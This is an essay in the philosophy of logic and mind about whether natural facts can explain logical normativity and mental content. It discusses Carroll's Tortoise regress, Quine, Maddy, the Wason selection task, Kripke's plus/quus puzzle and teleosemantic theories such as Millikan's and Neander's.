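Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is about what happens when someone refuses to draw a conclusion. The two characters discuss an argument from Euclid.

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
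- B: Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- Z: So those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic.

1. Achilles says that the Tortoise must also accept C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C and has Achilles write it in his notebook.
2. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from them. The Tortoise replies that this is another claim, D: if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. He accepts D too, and Achilles writes it down.
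3. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. He points out that he needn't do so until he has granted E, which adds D to the list of claims that together guarantee Z.

The narrator returns after some months, near the end of *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, and finds the notebook almost full. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and says there are several million to come.

The usual moral drawn from Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise is that a rule of inference is not another premise. The card machine gets from W and W→R to R because of its switches, and no card states the rule it follows. If we replaced the switches with a card stating modus ponens, the machine would do nothing. The Tortoise is like that altered machine, because he accepts every premise but has nothing that takes him from the premises to the conclusion.

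That explains how anyone manages to infer anything, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the Tortoise. A machine without switches isn't making a mistake, but the Tortoise seems to be. Achilles can point out that Z can't be false if A and B are true, but this is just C, which the Tortoise already accepts. The Tortoise could accept any other fact as a further premise and still not infer Z, whether the fact was about brains, the structure of the world or an eternal realm of truths. So it would be unfair to reject naturalism because natural facts wouldn't make him infer Z. But we can still ask a naturalist what makes it true that he *ought* to infer it.

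### Logic by convention

In the 1930s, Rudolf Carnap, A. J. Ayer and other empiricists said that the truths of logic hold because of how we have decided to use words like "if" and "not". On this view, "If it rained, it rained" is true for the same sort of reason that there are twelve inches in a foot. This seemed to explain logic without appealing to laws of psychology or eternal truths.

Quine used Carroll's regress against this in "Truth by Convention" (1936). There are infinitely many truths of logic, so nobody could adopt them one at a time. The conventions have to be general. Slightly simplified, one of them might say that whenever P and "if P then Q" are both true, Q is to count as true. Someone might apply it like this:

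1. Whenever P and "if P then Q" are both true, Q is to count as true.
2. "The street is wet" and "if the street is wet, it rained" are both true.
3. So "it rained" is to count as true.

To get from 1 and 2 to 3, we have to apply a general statement to a particular case and then use modus ponens. But modus ponens is what the convention was supposed to create. We could adopt a further convention that permits this step, but we would have to apply that one too.

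A conventionalist can reply that people follow conventions, such as those of grammar, long before anyone states them. Quine accepted that this was possible, but thought that the word "convention" then explained nothing, because it would only name the fact that people firmly accept certain sentences. He dismissed the reply too quickly, since David Lewis later showed that there can be real conventions nobody ever agreed to, when people do something because others do it and would have done something else if others had. But that doesn't rescue conventionalism about logic. If English speakers had used the word "if" to mean "and", the sentences we now use to state modus ponens would have meant something else, but it would still have been impossible for a wet street to guarantee that it had rained when it hadn't.

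### Quine on revising logic

Quine held that logic is continuous with the rest of science. When a thermometer reads 97 in boiling water, the reading counts against a whole group of beliefs, and in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) he included the laws of logic in that group. He thought we could revise them, but hardly ever do because so much else would have to change.

One serious proposal to revise a law of logic comes from physics. Ordinarily, if P is true, and either Q or R is true, then either P and Q are both true or P and R are. In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for quantum mechanics without this law. Roughly, a particle can have a precise momentum and be somewhere, although we cannot say of any particular place that the particle has that momentum *and* is there. Putnam defended the proposal in 1968 but later gave it up, and most physicists have kept ordinary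 logic and changed their picture of particles instead. Other logicians have built systems that allow some contradictions to be true without implying that everything is true. So we can at least discuss changing even a law that Frege thought eternal.

The main difficulty is that a thermometer reading conflicts with a group of beliefs only if the beliefs imply a different reading, and it takes logic to work out what they imply. So people must already be using some logic before they can revise anything. In the 1970s Saul Kripke made a related point, drawn from Carroll. Someone who has never inferred anything about a particular case from a statement about all cases can't start by accepting the rule for doing so as a promising hypothesis, because the rule is itself a statement about all cases and she wouldn't be able to apply it. This seems right, and it means people can't choose their most basic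 rules of inference the way they choose a theory of heat. But it doesn't show that those rules are beyond criticism, since someone who already uses a rule can stop using it in an area where it causes trouble.

Quine can say that the woman ought to infer that it rained because modus ponens belongs to the system of beliefs that best predicts what we observe. This is again the engineer's "ought", which gives her a reason to keep the rule but does less to explain why she would be making a mistake if she accepted the premises this morning and refused the conclusion. Quine also offers no separate account of what makes logical truths true, because he thought the question had no clear sense when asked about logic alone.

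### Maddy on logic and the structure of the world

Penelope Maddy, an American philosopher who shares much of Quine's naturalism, thinks this is a legitimate question. In *The philosophy of logic*, Maddy (2012) surveys philosophers' answers from Kant to Putnam. Turp (2011), in *Naturalism and the Problem of Normativity*, sets out her own answer from *Second Philosophy* (2007). She claims that elementary logic is true of the world because of the world's general structure, that people believe it because their most basic cognitive mechanisms detect this structure, and that they have those mechanisms because they live in a world with that structure.

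Maddy uses "structure" to mean that there are objects, that they have properties and stand in relations, and that some situations are combinations of others or depend on others. If either rain or the truck wet the street, and the truck did not, then rain did. On Maddy's view, this is true regardless of how anybody thinks or what their words mean, because the "either … or" situation is nothing more than one or the other of its parts being so. If one part is missing, the other must be there.

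She supports the claim about cognitive mechanisms with experiments on infants. By about three months, infants pick out objects as connected, bounded things whose parts move together. At ten months, they look longer than usual when one billiard ball hits another and the second moves only after a delay. This is good evidence that infants are aware of objects and of some ways in which events depend on one another, but it isn't yet evidence that they infer anything.

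Maddy thinks that the structure breaks down for subatomic particles, so that elementary logic isn't true of them. It follows that logic is not necessary, and she accepts this. She thinks it seems necessary only because of how our minds work. That is a considerable concession to psychologism from someone who otherwise agrees with Frege, and many philosophers will find it too high a price. (It is also possible to ground logic in the world without being a naturalist. Gila Sher does so, as she explains in *Logical Realism*, where she compares her theory with Maddy's.)

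Turp argues that none of this explains why we ought to reason logically. Perhaps people favour themselves over others because they were once helpless infants, but this would be no argument against treating people impartially. In the same way, he says, the origin of our logical habits can't justify them. This is a good objection to justifying logic by the claims about our minds. It is less effective against the claim about the world, which explains why the inference works and not just why we make it. Anyone who wants to know whether it rained has an excellent reason to use a method that can't lead from truths to a falsehood.

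Gilbert Harman pointed out in *Change in View* (1986) that logic doesn't determine what anyone should infer. If the woman sees the truck drive off after soaking the street, she should stop believing that a wet street means rain, not conclude that it rained. Nor should she fill her mind with every trivial consequence of what she believes. Modus ponens implies only that she is wrong about something if she believes that the street is wet, that if it is wet it rained, and that it didn't rain. Maddy can explain why these beliefs can't all be true. To get an "ought" from that, Maddy needs only the principle that people ought not to believe falsehoods, which Frege needed too. So on this point her account does about as well as his, without appealing to an eternal realm.

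### Why our logical beliefs are mostly right

If the facts of logic don't depend on us, it is puzzling that our beliefs about them are mostly true. Our beliefs don't make modus ponens valid, and its validity doesn't cause our beliefs in the way that a wet street causes us to believe it is wet, so the match between them looks like a remarkable coincidence. Hartry Field raised this kind of problem for mathematics in the 1980s, developing an argument of Paul Benacerraf's, and *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic* (Schechter 2010) examines it for logic.

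*Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?* (Schechter 2018) compares the challenge to tossing a coin a thousand times and finding that it came up heads on exactly the prime-numbered tosses. We would suspect that the pattern had an explanation, and calling it an accident would count against a theory. In the case of logic, we might look for an explanation we had missed, or conclude that logic isn't independent of us after all. Unlike Plantinga's argument, the challenge doesn't conclude that we should stop trusting our minds.

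One reply is that once we know why we have our logical beliefs, there is nothing left to explain. Baras (2017) argues in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable* that even those who think the truths in question have no causes can in principle explain why their beliefs match them. As Schechter presents the argument, it relies on the fact that logical truths can't be false. If evolution or upbringing made it likely that we would believe them, it was equally likely that our beliefs would be true. Schechter answers with the example of a coin that comes up heads a thousand times in a row. We might be able to explain each toss by the movement of the coin and the air without knowing why they were *all* heads. This seems right, because an account of our beliefs that would work just as well if they were false doesn't explain why they are true.

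Schechter's own explanation is evolutionary. In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, he first argues that we are right about logical truths because we work them out using good rules of inference. He then asks why our ancestors would have needed such rules, given that a valid conclusion adds no information to the premises. He answers that deduction puts information into a form that people can use. A thirsty man may know that a glass of water is either here or over there, and that it isn't here, but he won't walk over there until he puts the two facts together. Deduction would have been especially useful for long-term planning, where people have to combine information from many sources, mistakes have serious consequences and there is time to think.

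Our ancestors had no need to reason about the geology of Mars, though, let alone all possible worlds. Schechter thinks that rules with such a wide range could have arisen as a side effect. Our ancestors needed rules that were reliable about ordinary things and didn't take much brainpower. The simplest such rules have no exceptions, and a rule that applied only to tigers and berries would have been more complicated. He claims only that this could have happened, which is enough to show that the match needn't be a coincidence.

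Field doubts that natural selection could explain, even in principle, why we have the correct logic. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they spread because they pump blood. We can tell because a silent heart that pumped would have been just as useful. Field asks whether our ancestors benefited from having the *correct* logic or from having *this* logic, which happens to be correct. To find out, we would have to imagine that a very different logic was correct and ask who would have survived, and we have no idea how to reason about such a case. Schechter replies that several logics would have been close enough to correct, and simple and powerful enough to use. Intuitionistic logic, for example, lacks the law that every statement is either true or false, but it would probably have served our ancestors well. If our ancestors could have ended up with any of these logics, then the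 features those logics share mattered, and one of those features is being roughly correct.

This is a good answer to Field, but it limits what selection can explain. Selection can explain why we are roughly right about logic, which fits the fact that logicians still argue about the details. But if intuitionistic logic would have served us as well as classical logic, selection doesn't explain why we have the correct one, if we do. Maddy's theory includes a similar explanation, since she thinks the structure of the world shaped our minds.

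### How people do on logic problems

Anyone who thinks evolution made us reliable about logic has to account for an experiment the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. In the standard version, people see four cards, marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards they would need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

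The answer is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is pointless, since the rule doesn't say what has to be behind an even number. When Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled four early experiments in 1970, only 5 of 128 students had chosen correctly. Another 59 had chosen the equivalent of E and 4, and 42 had chosen only the E. People do far better with some familiar rules. In a 1982 study by Richard Griggs and James Cox, nearly three quarters of the students saw that they should check the beer drinker and the underage customer to enforce a drinking age.

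These results seem to count against Heymans, who thought people always follow the laws of logic once they understand the premises. They are less of a problem for Schechter, who says people have good rules and sometimes fail to apply them. But the distinction between having a rule and applying it needs independent support, or it could be used to explain away any result.

Some support comes from a 1998 experiment in which David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the problem to 143 undergraduates. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% got it right. The others discussed it in 20 groups of five or six, and 75% of the groups got it right. Some groups probably worked out the answer together, although the samples were small. If each student had a 9% chance of solving the problem alone, only about 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six would include anyone who could.

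Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, in a 2011 paper and later in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), explain such results by proposing that reasoning evolved more to help people persuade others and judge their arguments than to help individuals think better. A student working alone picks the cards that the rule mentions, because they seem relevant, and then uses reasoning to defend the choice. In a group, someone objects, and people notice flaws in each other's ideas that they miss in their own. Their account explains the gap between individuals and groups better than the idea that reasoning evolved for private planning, though Schechter also allows for social explanations. It is weaker as a claim about evolution, because an ability can work best in conversation without having evolved for it.

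The students in these groups gave up their answers because someone had shown them that they were wrong, so they evidently treated the rule as binding on people who had broken it. A psychologist can explain why they did so, but the percentages don't show whether they were right to. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that choosing E and 4 is often sensible, because most everyday rules are about fairly rare things, such as ravens being black, and looking at black things can then tell you more than looking at things that aren't black. If Oaksford and Chater are right, many of the students were doing a different task rather well. To decide whether the students made a mistake, we have to decide which standard applies to them, and both sides in that dispute accept the same data.

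Experiments on infants can help answer the narrower question of whether people need language to reason. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and his colleagues (2018) showed short films to infants of 12 and 19 months. Two objects with identical top halves, such as a dinosaur and a flower, went behind a screen. A cup scooped one up so that only its top showed, and the infants couldn't tell which it was. The screen then moved to reveal the dinosaur, so the flower had to be in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to hold another dinosaur than when it held the flower. Their pupils also widened at the moment when they could have worked out what was in the cup, and widened less in films where they had already seen its contents. Adults who watched similar films showed much the same pattern.

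So infants who can hardly speak seem to rule out one of two possibilities and infer the other. That supports Maddy's claim about basic cognitive mechanisms, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reason this way only because of linguistic conventions. But the infants may not have had the concept "or". They could have guessed that the cup held the dinosaur and switched to the flower when they saw the dinosaur elsewhere. In 2016, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey tested older children by hiding one sticker in each of two pairs of cups and then showing them that one cup was empty, so the other cup in that pair had to hold a sticker. Children of three and over tended to choose that cup, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not, which suggests that the younger children hadn't understood how the two possibilities were linked.

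Even if the more generous interpretation is correct, it shows only that the infants have an ability. We wouldn't say that an infant who looked equally long at both endings had done anything wrong, but we do say this of a student who insists on turning over the 4 after hearing why it is pointless. Measuring how long infants look at a cup can't explain that judgment.

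## Whether natural facts can settle what a thought is about

People who argue over whether a student reasoned correctly assume that the student was following one rule and not another. Saul Kripke, an American logician, asked what makes this assumption true in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Scholars disagree about how much of the argument is Wittgenstein's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke's description of it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke".

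### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has never done a sum with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then tells her that, given how she has always used the word "plus", she should have said 5. Perhaps she has never meant addition by it. Perhaps she meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

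Every sum she has done so far comes out the same either way, so her past answers don't show which function she meant.

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he couldn't find one. Most adults have added larger numbers, but everyone has a limit, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from plus only beyond it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic allows the woman a perfect memory of everything she has said, done and felt. The problem is therefore whether there was any fact about what she meant, not how she could *know* it. If no fact made it true that she meant plus yesterday, the same goes for what she means today.

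She might say that she learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting them all. The sceptic will ask what she meant by "counting". A picture or feeling in her mind wouldn't help, since people can apply the same picture in different ways. The problem also extends beyond arithmetic. "Green" might have meant green until some future date and blue afterwards, and the content of her belief that it rained is as open to doubt as the content of her belief about a sum.

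### What she would have said

The obvious naturalist reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to give the sum. If anyone had asked her for 68 + 57 yesterday, she would have said 125. This reply rules out the original quus, but Kripke raises three objections to it.

One objection is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give their sum. We can then define a new quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also cover cases that will never arise. A fragile glass on Earth would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that we can imagine the same glass near Alpha Centauri, but to add numbers that long the woman would need a brain the size of the universe.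 With a brain like that she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks she therefore has the potential to be world champion.

Blackburn also suggested looking at the procedure she repeats. To add 68 and 57, she adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 6, 5 and the 1 she carried. The steps are the same for numbers of any length. To compute quus, she would also have to check whether either number was 57 or more, and nothing in her does that. Critics usually object that calling this a "procedure" already assumes she is following a rule. We can avoid that assumption by describing it as a mechanism, but the mechanism will eventually wear out, and the sceptic can ask why it counts as one that carries on through every column rather than one that stops after a billion.

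David Lewis accepted the naive answer that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding means doing something different, and nothing about the speaker amounts to an intention to do something different. He held that some properties are more natural than others, and that when a word's use fits more than one candidate meaning, the word stands for the more natural one. Boghossian doubts that the kind of naturalness that matters to laws of nature applies to mathematical functions, which is a fair worry. Critics also object that people know what they mean without working out which candidate is more natural. This seems less serious, because a fact can settle what someone means even if she never consults it.

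Another objection is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he says that 19 + 19 is 28. We want to say that he means plus and gets the answer wrong. But if his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and he never makes a mistake. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that only stable dispositions in normal situations count, when a person is clear-headed and not drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a clear-headed person who gives sums might still mean another function and be answering wrongly, and that we can rule this out only by stipulating that she means plus. This doesn't fully answer Warren, who proposes that meaning plus consists in giving sums in those conditions. Smith is a more serious problem for his proposal, because someone can be unable to carry even when sober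 and rested.

Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what she will say, whereas meaning plus bears on what she *should* say. Many philosophers now resist this. If she means plus, 125 is the correct answer, but perhaps "correct" only implies that 68 plus 57 is 125. Whether she ought to give it depends on other things, such as whether the person asking is a thief who wants to know how much is in the safe. So this objection may add little to the one about mistakes, which already concerns what makes an answer correct.

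### Doing without the missing fact

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus. He says we may still *say* she does, provided her answers agree with ours often enough. Saying so is useful because people who want five apples need to know which grocers count as they do. John Searle objected that if nothing fixes what we mean by "plus", nothing fixes what we mean by "agree" either. Allan Gibbard suggested that claims about meaning express plans, but this has a similar problem. Suppose Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" Something has to make this express a plan to write a fugue, rather than a plan to write a fugue before some date and a novel after it.

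Alex Rosenberg, who denies that anything is about anything, can accept the sceptic's conclusion. Most philosophers who despair of explaining meaning say instead that meaning is a basic fact that doesn't consist in anything else. Kripke thought this answer desperate. John McDowell thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting. Any interpretation would then need interpreting too, so there must be a way of understanding a rule that isn't an interpretation.

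Boghossian later raised a difficulty even for people who take meaning as basic. To follow a rule, one seems to have to infer what it requires in the present case. But inferring is itself following a rule, so one could never start. Alexander Miller replies that someone with the right training applies a rule without any further inference. Philosophers drew much the same lesson from Lewis Carroll's Tortoise. Miller's reply stops the regress, but it doesn't explain how training can leave a finite animal in a state that covers infinitely many cases.

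### Ross on pure functions

James Ross, an American philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, thought that no physical state could do that. Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, sums up his argument in three lines:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring a number and reasoning by modus ponens. It is determinate if it has one definite form and no other form incompatible with it. Ross (1992) writes in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* that someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. Squaring works the same way for every number, including numbers too long for anyone to say.

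Ross argues that a calculator never really adds. However long it runs, its outputs also fit some other function, such as one that gives ordinary sums for 10⁴⁰ years and one more than the sum after that. Describing its inner workings in more detail doesn't help, because they fit both functions too. Kripke concluded from cases like this that there is no fact about which function the machine computes. Ross concluded that it computes neither, because nobody can be adding if what they do is equally a case of something else. In his view, calculators simulate adding, much as puppets simulate walking. He holds that people really do add, and infers that something in their thinking isn't physical.

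A materialist might answer that people, too, only simulate addition. Ross replied that, if so, nobody has ever reasoned validly or proved a theorem. Also, to claim that we merely simulate addition, a person has to think of addition itself rather than a similar function, and that thought is as definite as the one the materialist wants to deny. Both points make premise 1 hard to give up.

Premise 2 is much more doubtful. Peter Dillard objects in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) that there is a definite physical difference between an "and" gate and an "or" gate in a circuit. Feser replies in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013) that a circuit behaving like an "and" gate might be a faulty gate of another kind, and that only the designer's intentions settle which it is. Brian Leftow suggests that a brain together with its surroundings might fix what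 the brain alone does not. Feser replies that including the surroundings only makes the machine bigger, since we can still ask whether the whole arrangement is adding or is a faulty quadder.

That reply works only if no natural fact distinguishes working properly from malfunctioning. Many naturalists think some natural facts do. A kidney can be faulty even though nobody designed it, apparently because of what kidneys did for earlier animals. Ross wrote about what a process does and would do, but hardly considered how it came to exist. So the calculator example alone doesn't establish premise 2.

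It is also unclear how an immaterial mind would help settle what a thought is about. Kripke thought any finite state of mind could be given a quus-like interpretation. Feser says this holds for sensations and mental images but not for concepts. However, Kripke had also considered whether the woman grasps an abstract meaning, and he asked what would make her state a grasp of plus rather than quus. If an immaterial state can have a definite meaning without further explanation, McDowell can claim the same for a living animal's understanding.

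### Content as information

Most naturalists try to find the fact that Kripke thought was missing, and they usually start with causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. It is a picture of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Resemblance can't be the reason, since the photograph looks equally like both twins.

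Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old, and smoke means fire. Fred Dretske developed this idea in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), using the notion of information from communications engineering. On his account, an event carries the information that something is so if, given certain background conditions, the event wouldn't occur unless it were so. This account is attractive to a naturalist because nobody has to interpret the rings for them to carry information about the tree's age.

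The trouble is that information can't be false, whereas people often think false things. If there is no fire, the smoke doesn't mean fire. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the "disjunction problem". Suppose horses regularly cause a certain brain state in a man, and we want to say that the state means *horse*. If a cow causes it one dark night, we want to say that he has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if the state means whatever causes it, then it means *horse or cow on a dark night*, so he was right, and the same reasoning applies to any other apparent mistake.

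One solution is to count only what causes the state in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This excludes the cow, but it still counts some causes that the state isn't about. Even in good light, a horse causes the state by way of a pattern on the man's retina, and he isn't thinking about his retina. Asking him what jockeys ride will also cause the state in normal conditions, but he will be thinking about horses, not the question. We would also need to rule out that the state means *horse* by day and *horse or cow* after dark.

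Dretske first proposed that the state gets its meaning while the man is learning, and that errors come later. Fodor pointed out that people never clearly finish learning. More seriously, if the man had met a cow in the dark on the last day of his training, it would have caused the state too. Saying that his teacher *meant* him to learn about horses only would rely on the sort of thing the theory is supposed to explain.

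### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, was that mistakes depend on getting things right, but not the other way round. Cows cause horse-thoughts only because horses do. If horses stopped causing them, cows that look like horses would stop as well. If cows stopped causing them, say because the man bought a torch, horses would carry on. So a state X means *horse* if:

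1. it is a law that horses cause X;
2. whenever anything else causes X, its doing so depends on horses causing X, and not vice versa;
3. this dependence holds at a time, and is not just a matter of which came first.

Fodor added the third condition because of examples like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made the dogs salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivating doesn't mean *food*.

The theory handles the cow and the question about jockeys well, but it has trouble with an electrode. A surgeon who can produce X by stimulating the right neurons could presumably do so even if horses had no effect on the man, so condition 2 fails. Since a surgeon could in principle produce nearly any brain state this way, hardly any state would have a meaning. The theory also has trouble with things that nobody can tell apart. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, anything that stopped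 one from causing jade-thoughts would have stopped the other, so the dependence ran both ways.

The most serious complaint is that we don't know why the dependence should hold. The natural explanation, that X means *horse* and the man mistakes the cow for one, uses meaning to explain the dependence, whereas Fodor needed the dependence to explain meaning. He could insist that his theory requires only that the dependence between the laws hold, whatever underlies it. But until somebody describes a mechanism that would produce it without relying on meaning, it is hard to tell whether the theory has reduced meaning or only redescribed it.

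### Content from biological function

Teleosemantics is the theory that content depends on the biological functions of inner states and of the mechanisms that produce or use them. On the usual view, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that caused them to be selected. So a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make noise, and a diseased heart keeps that function even if it can't pump.

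This gives the naturalist a kind of error that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), proponents regard these standards as purely descriptive, and don't think it follows that a heart *ought* to pump in any prescriptive sense.

Ruth Millikan, one of the theory's founders, applied it to Kripke's problem in 1990. When a female hoverfly passes, a male turns and flies to intercept her. How far he turns depends on where her image is on his eye and how fast it is moving. Hoverflies have not made every possible turn, so we can invent a rule that agrees with all past turns but has an exception for an angle that never came up. But that exception never helped a male catch a female. Past males succeeded because their turns fitted the simple rule without the exception, so that is the rule hoverflies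 have the function of following.

Millikan's account improves on dispositional accounts, because a hoverfly with a damaged eye can be disposed to turn the wrong way and still be *supposed* to turn the right way. A sceptic can still say that the rule with the exception describes the past successes equally well. Millikan has to answer that it explains them less well, because the exception adds nothing to the explanation. That seems reasonable, but it relies on some explanations being better than others, much as David Lewis relied on some properties being more natural than others.

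Dretske also adopted functions in 1986, saying that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. He saw a difficulty in marine bacteria that die in too much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them align with the Earth's field and so direct them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake, but perhaps the magnets' only function is to indicate the local magnetic field, in which case they are working perfectly. Dretske answered that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can learn an unlimited number of new ways to detect it. Critics object that this denies content to inborn perception, and he later dropped the requirement for content in general.

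Millikan looks instead at how an animal uses a signal. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped past beavers only when there was danger. It still means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as enough past slaps were not. She explains signals inside an animal the same way, with one part of the brain producing the signal and another part acting on it.

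Karen Neander's theory bases what a perceptual state represents on what the perceptual system has the function of *responding to*. If past visual systems were selected for going into a certain state when something red was there, the state represents red. Light from the red thing also causes the state, but the state represents the thing rather than the light, because the system was selected for responding to the light as a means of responding to the thing, and not the reverse.

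### What the frog sees

The frog is the standard test case. It flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually food, but it will also snap at a lead pellet. Philosophers who agree that the frog's brain state has content because of natural selection still disagree about what that content is.

| View | What the frog's state represents | Pellet | Edible beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
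| Millikan | Frog food | Mistake | Correct |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | Correct | Correct |
| Nicholas Agar | Small, dark, moving frog food | Mistake | Correct |
| Manolo Martínez | Something like a fly | Mistake | Mistake |

Millikan reasons that snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food, so the state that triggers snapping represents food. Neander replies that no frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured that sensitivity. On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't mistaken, but frogs can still make mistakes. Those with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's hand, or even their own legs.

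Neander's answer fits better with how scientists explain vision, since they describe the visible features an animal picks out before they say how it uses them. Millikan's fits better with explaining why the frog snaps at all, but her approach can give odd results, as an example from Paul Pietroski shows. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state means there are no snorf about, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf in front of it and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. Most people would probably say that the kimu see red, as Neander's theory implies.

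Fodor thought these disagreements revealed a flaw in the whole approach. If all the flies in a pond are small, dark and moving, and everything small, dark and moving is a fly, then frogs benefit equally from snapping at either. Natural selection, he argued, can't determine which description to use. Even without that assumption, a trait is selected for a whole chain of effects. The frog's detector responded to small dark things, which led the frog to catch them, which fed it and so helped it breed, and any of these effects might be called the detector's function.

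Each theory above provides a way to determine what a thought is about, but the theories give different answers, and it isn't obvious what would show that one of them was right. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the existing replies to Fodor is convincing, then offers its own. The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that some philosophers regard the failure of the whole project as accepted wisdom, though the post itself maintains that the theories made important progress.

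Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that we needn't choose between saying that the frog's state represents food and saying that it represents small dark things. Perhaps nothing settles which it represents, much as nothing settles exactly how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. This seems sensible for frogs, but we can't say the same about ourselves, because we can wonder whether a small dark thing is food, and we couldn't do that if we had only one thought that didn't distinguish the two. So a theory that accepts indeterminacy in frogs still has to explain how people came to have thoughts that do distinguish them.

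### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact copy of him. This Swampman walks out, greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy. But he has no ancestors or past, so on the usual account of functions none of his parts has a function. If content depends on function, he has no beliefs and his remarks aren't about anything.

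Most people find this very hard to accept. Some defenders of teleosemantics avoid it by changing the account of function. Bence Nanay, for instance, says roughly that a trait's function is whatever it would do that would help the organism survive and reproduce. Swampman's heart and brain states then have functions straight away. Critics have attacked this account for other reasons.

Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman has no thoughts. They compare their theory to the discovery that water is H2O. People in 1700 could imagine water that was not H2O, but such water was not possible. Likewise, if thinking turns out to depend on a creature's history, our ability to imagine thinking without that history is no objection to the theory.

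The comparison helps only if there is independent reason to believe the theory. Chemists could show that being H2O explains why water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. It is less clear what Davidson's history explains, since Swampman would do everything that Davidson did for the same immediate physical reasons. Swampman is also a problem for anyone who accepts the theory but thinks that a physical copy of a conscious person must be conscious. If Swampman has a sensation of red, presumably it seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content. Dretske denied that Swampman would have the sensation.

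David Papineau replies instead that his theory is only about what beliefs are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so it doesn't matter whether a merely possible Swampman would have them. Peter Schulte objects that someone who wants to *reduce* belief to selected function can't also allow belief without it. Schulte seems right, because if there could be beliefs without a history of selection, then being a belief doesn't consist in having such a history.

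### Thoughts that selection never favoured

People also think about things that never made any difference to their ancestors. A man can want to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, though no earlier desire of that kind helped anyone reproduce. He can want to have been born in another century, though wanting this can't make it happen. He can also think about tomorrow, even though tomorrow's events did not cause that thought.

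Teleosemanticists reply that selection doesn't have to work on each thought separately. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose length and direction correspond to the distance and direction of the flowers. A dance that has never occurred before can still mean that there is nectar in a particular place, because bees have the function of producing dances that match places in this way. Millikan calls the new dance's function a *derived* function. Learning can create functions too.

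Papineau's theory suggests how thoughts might come to have a wider range of contents. A desire's content is the result it has the function of producing, and a belief's content is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If hunger sends someone to the fridge, the belief responsible is that there is food in the fridge. Once some simple beliefs and desires have contents, the concepts that make them up do too, and people can combine those concepts in new ways. This would deal with the iPhone, if we already have concepts of burying, trees and telephones. But a trip to the fridge depends on many beliefs at once, and on things the person may have no beliefs about, such as whether the kitchen has enough oxygen. Nobody has yet worked out the proposal in enough detail to show that it yields the right content for each belief.

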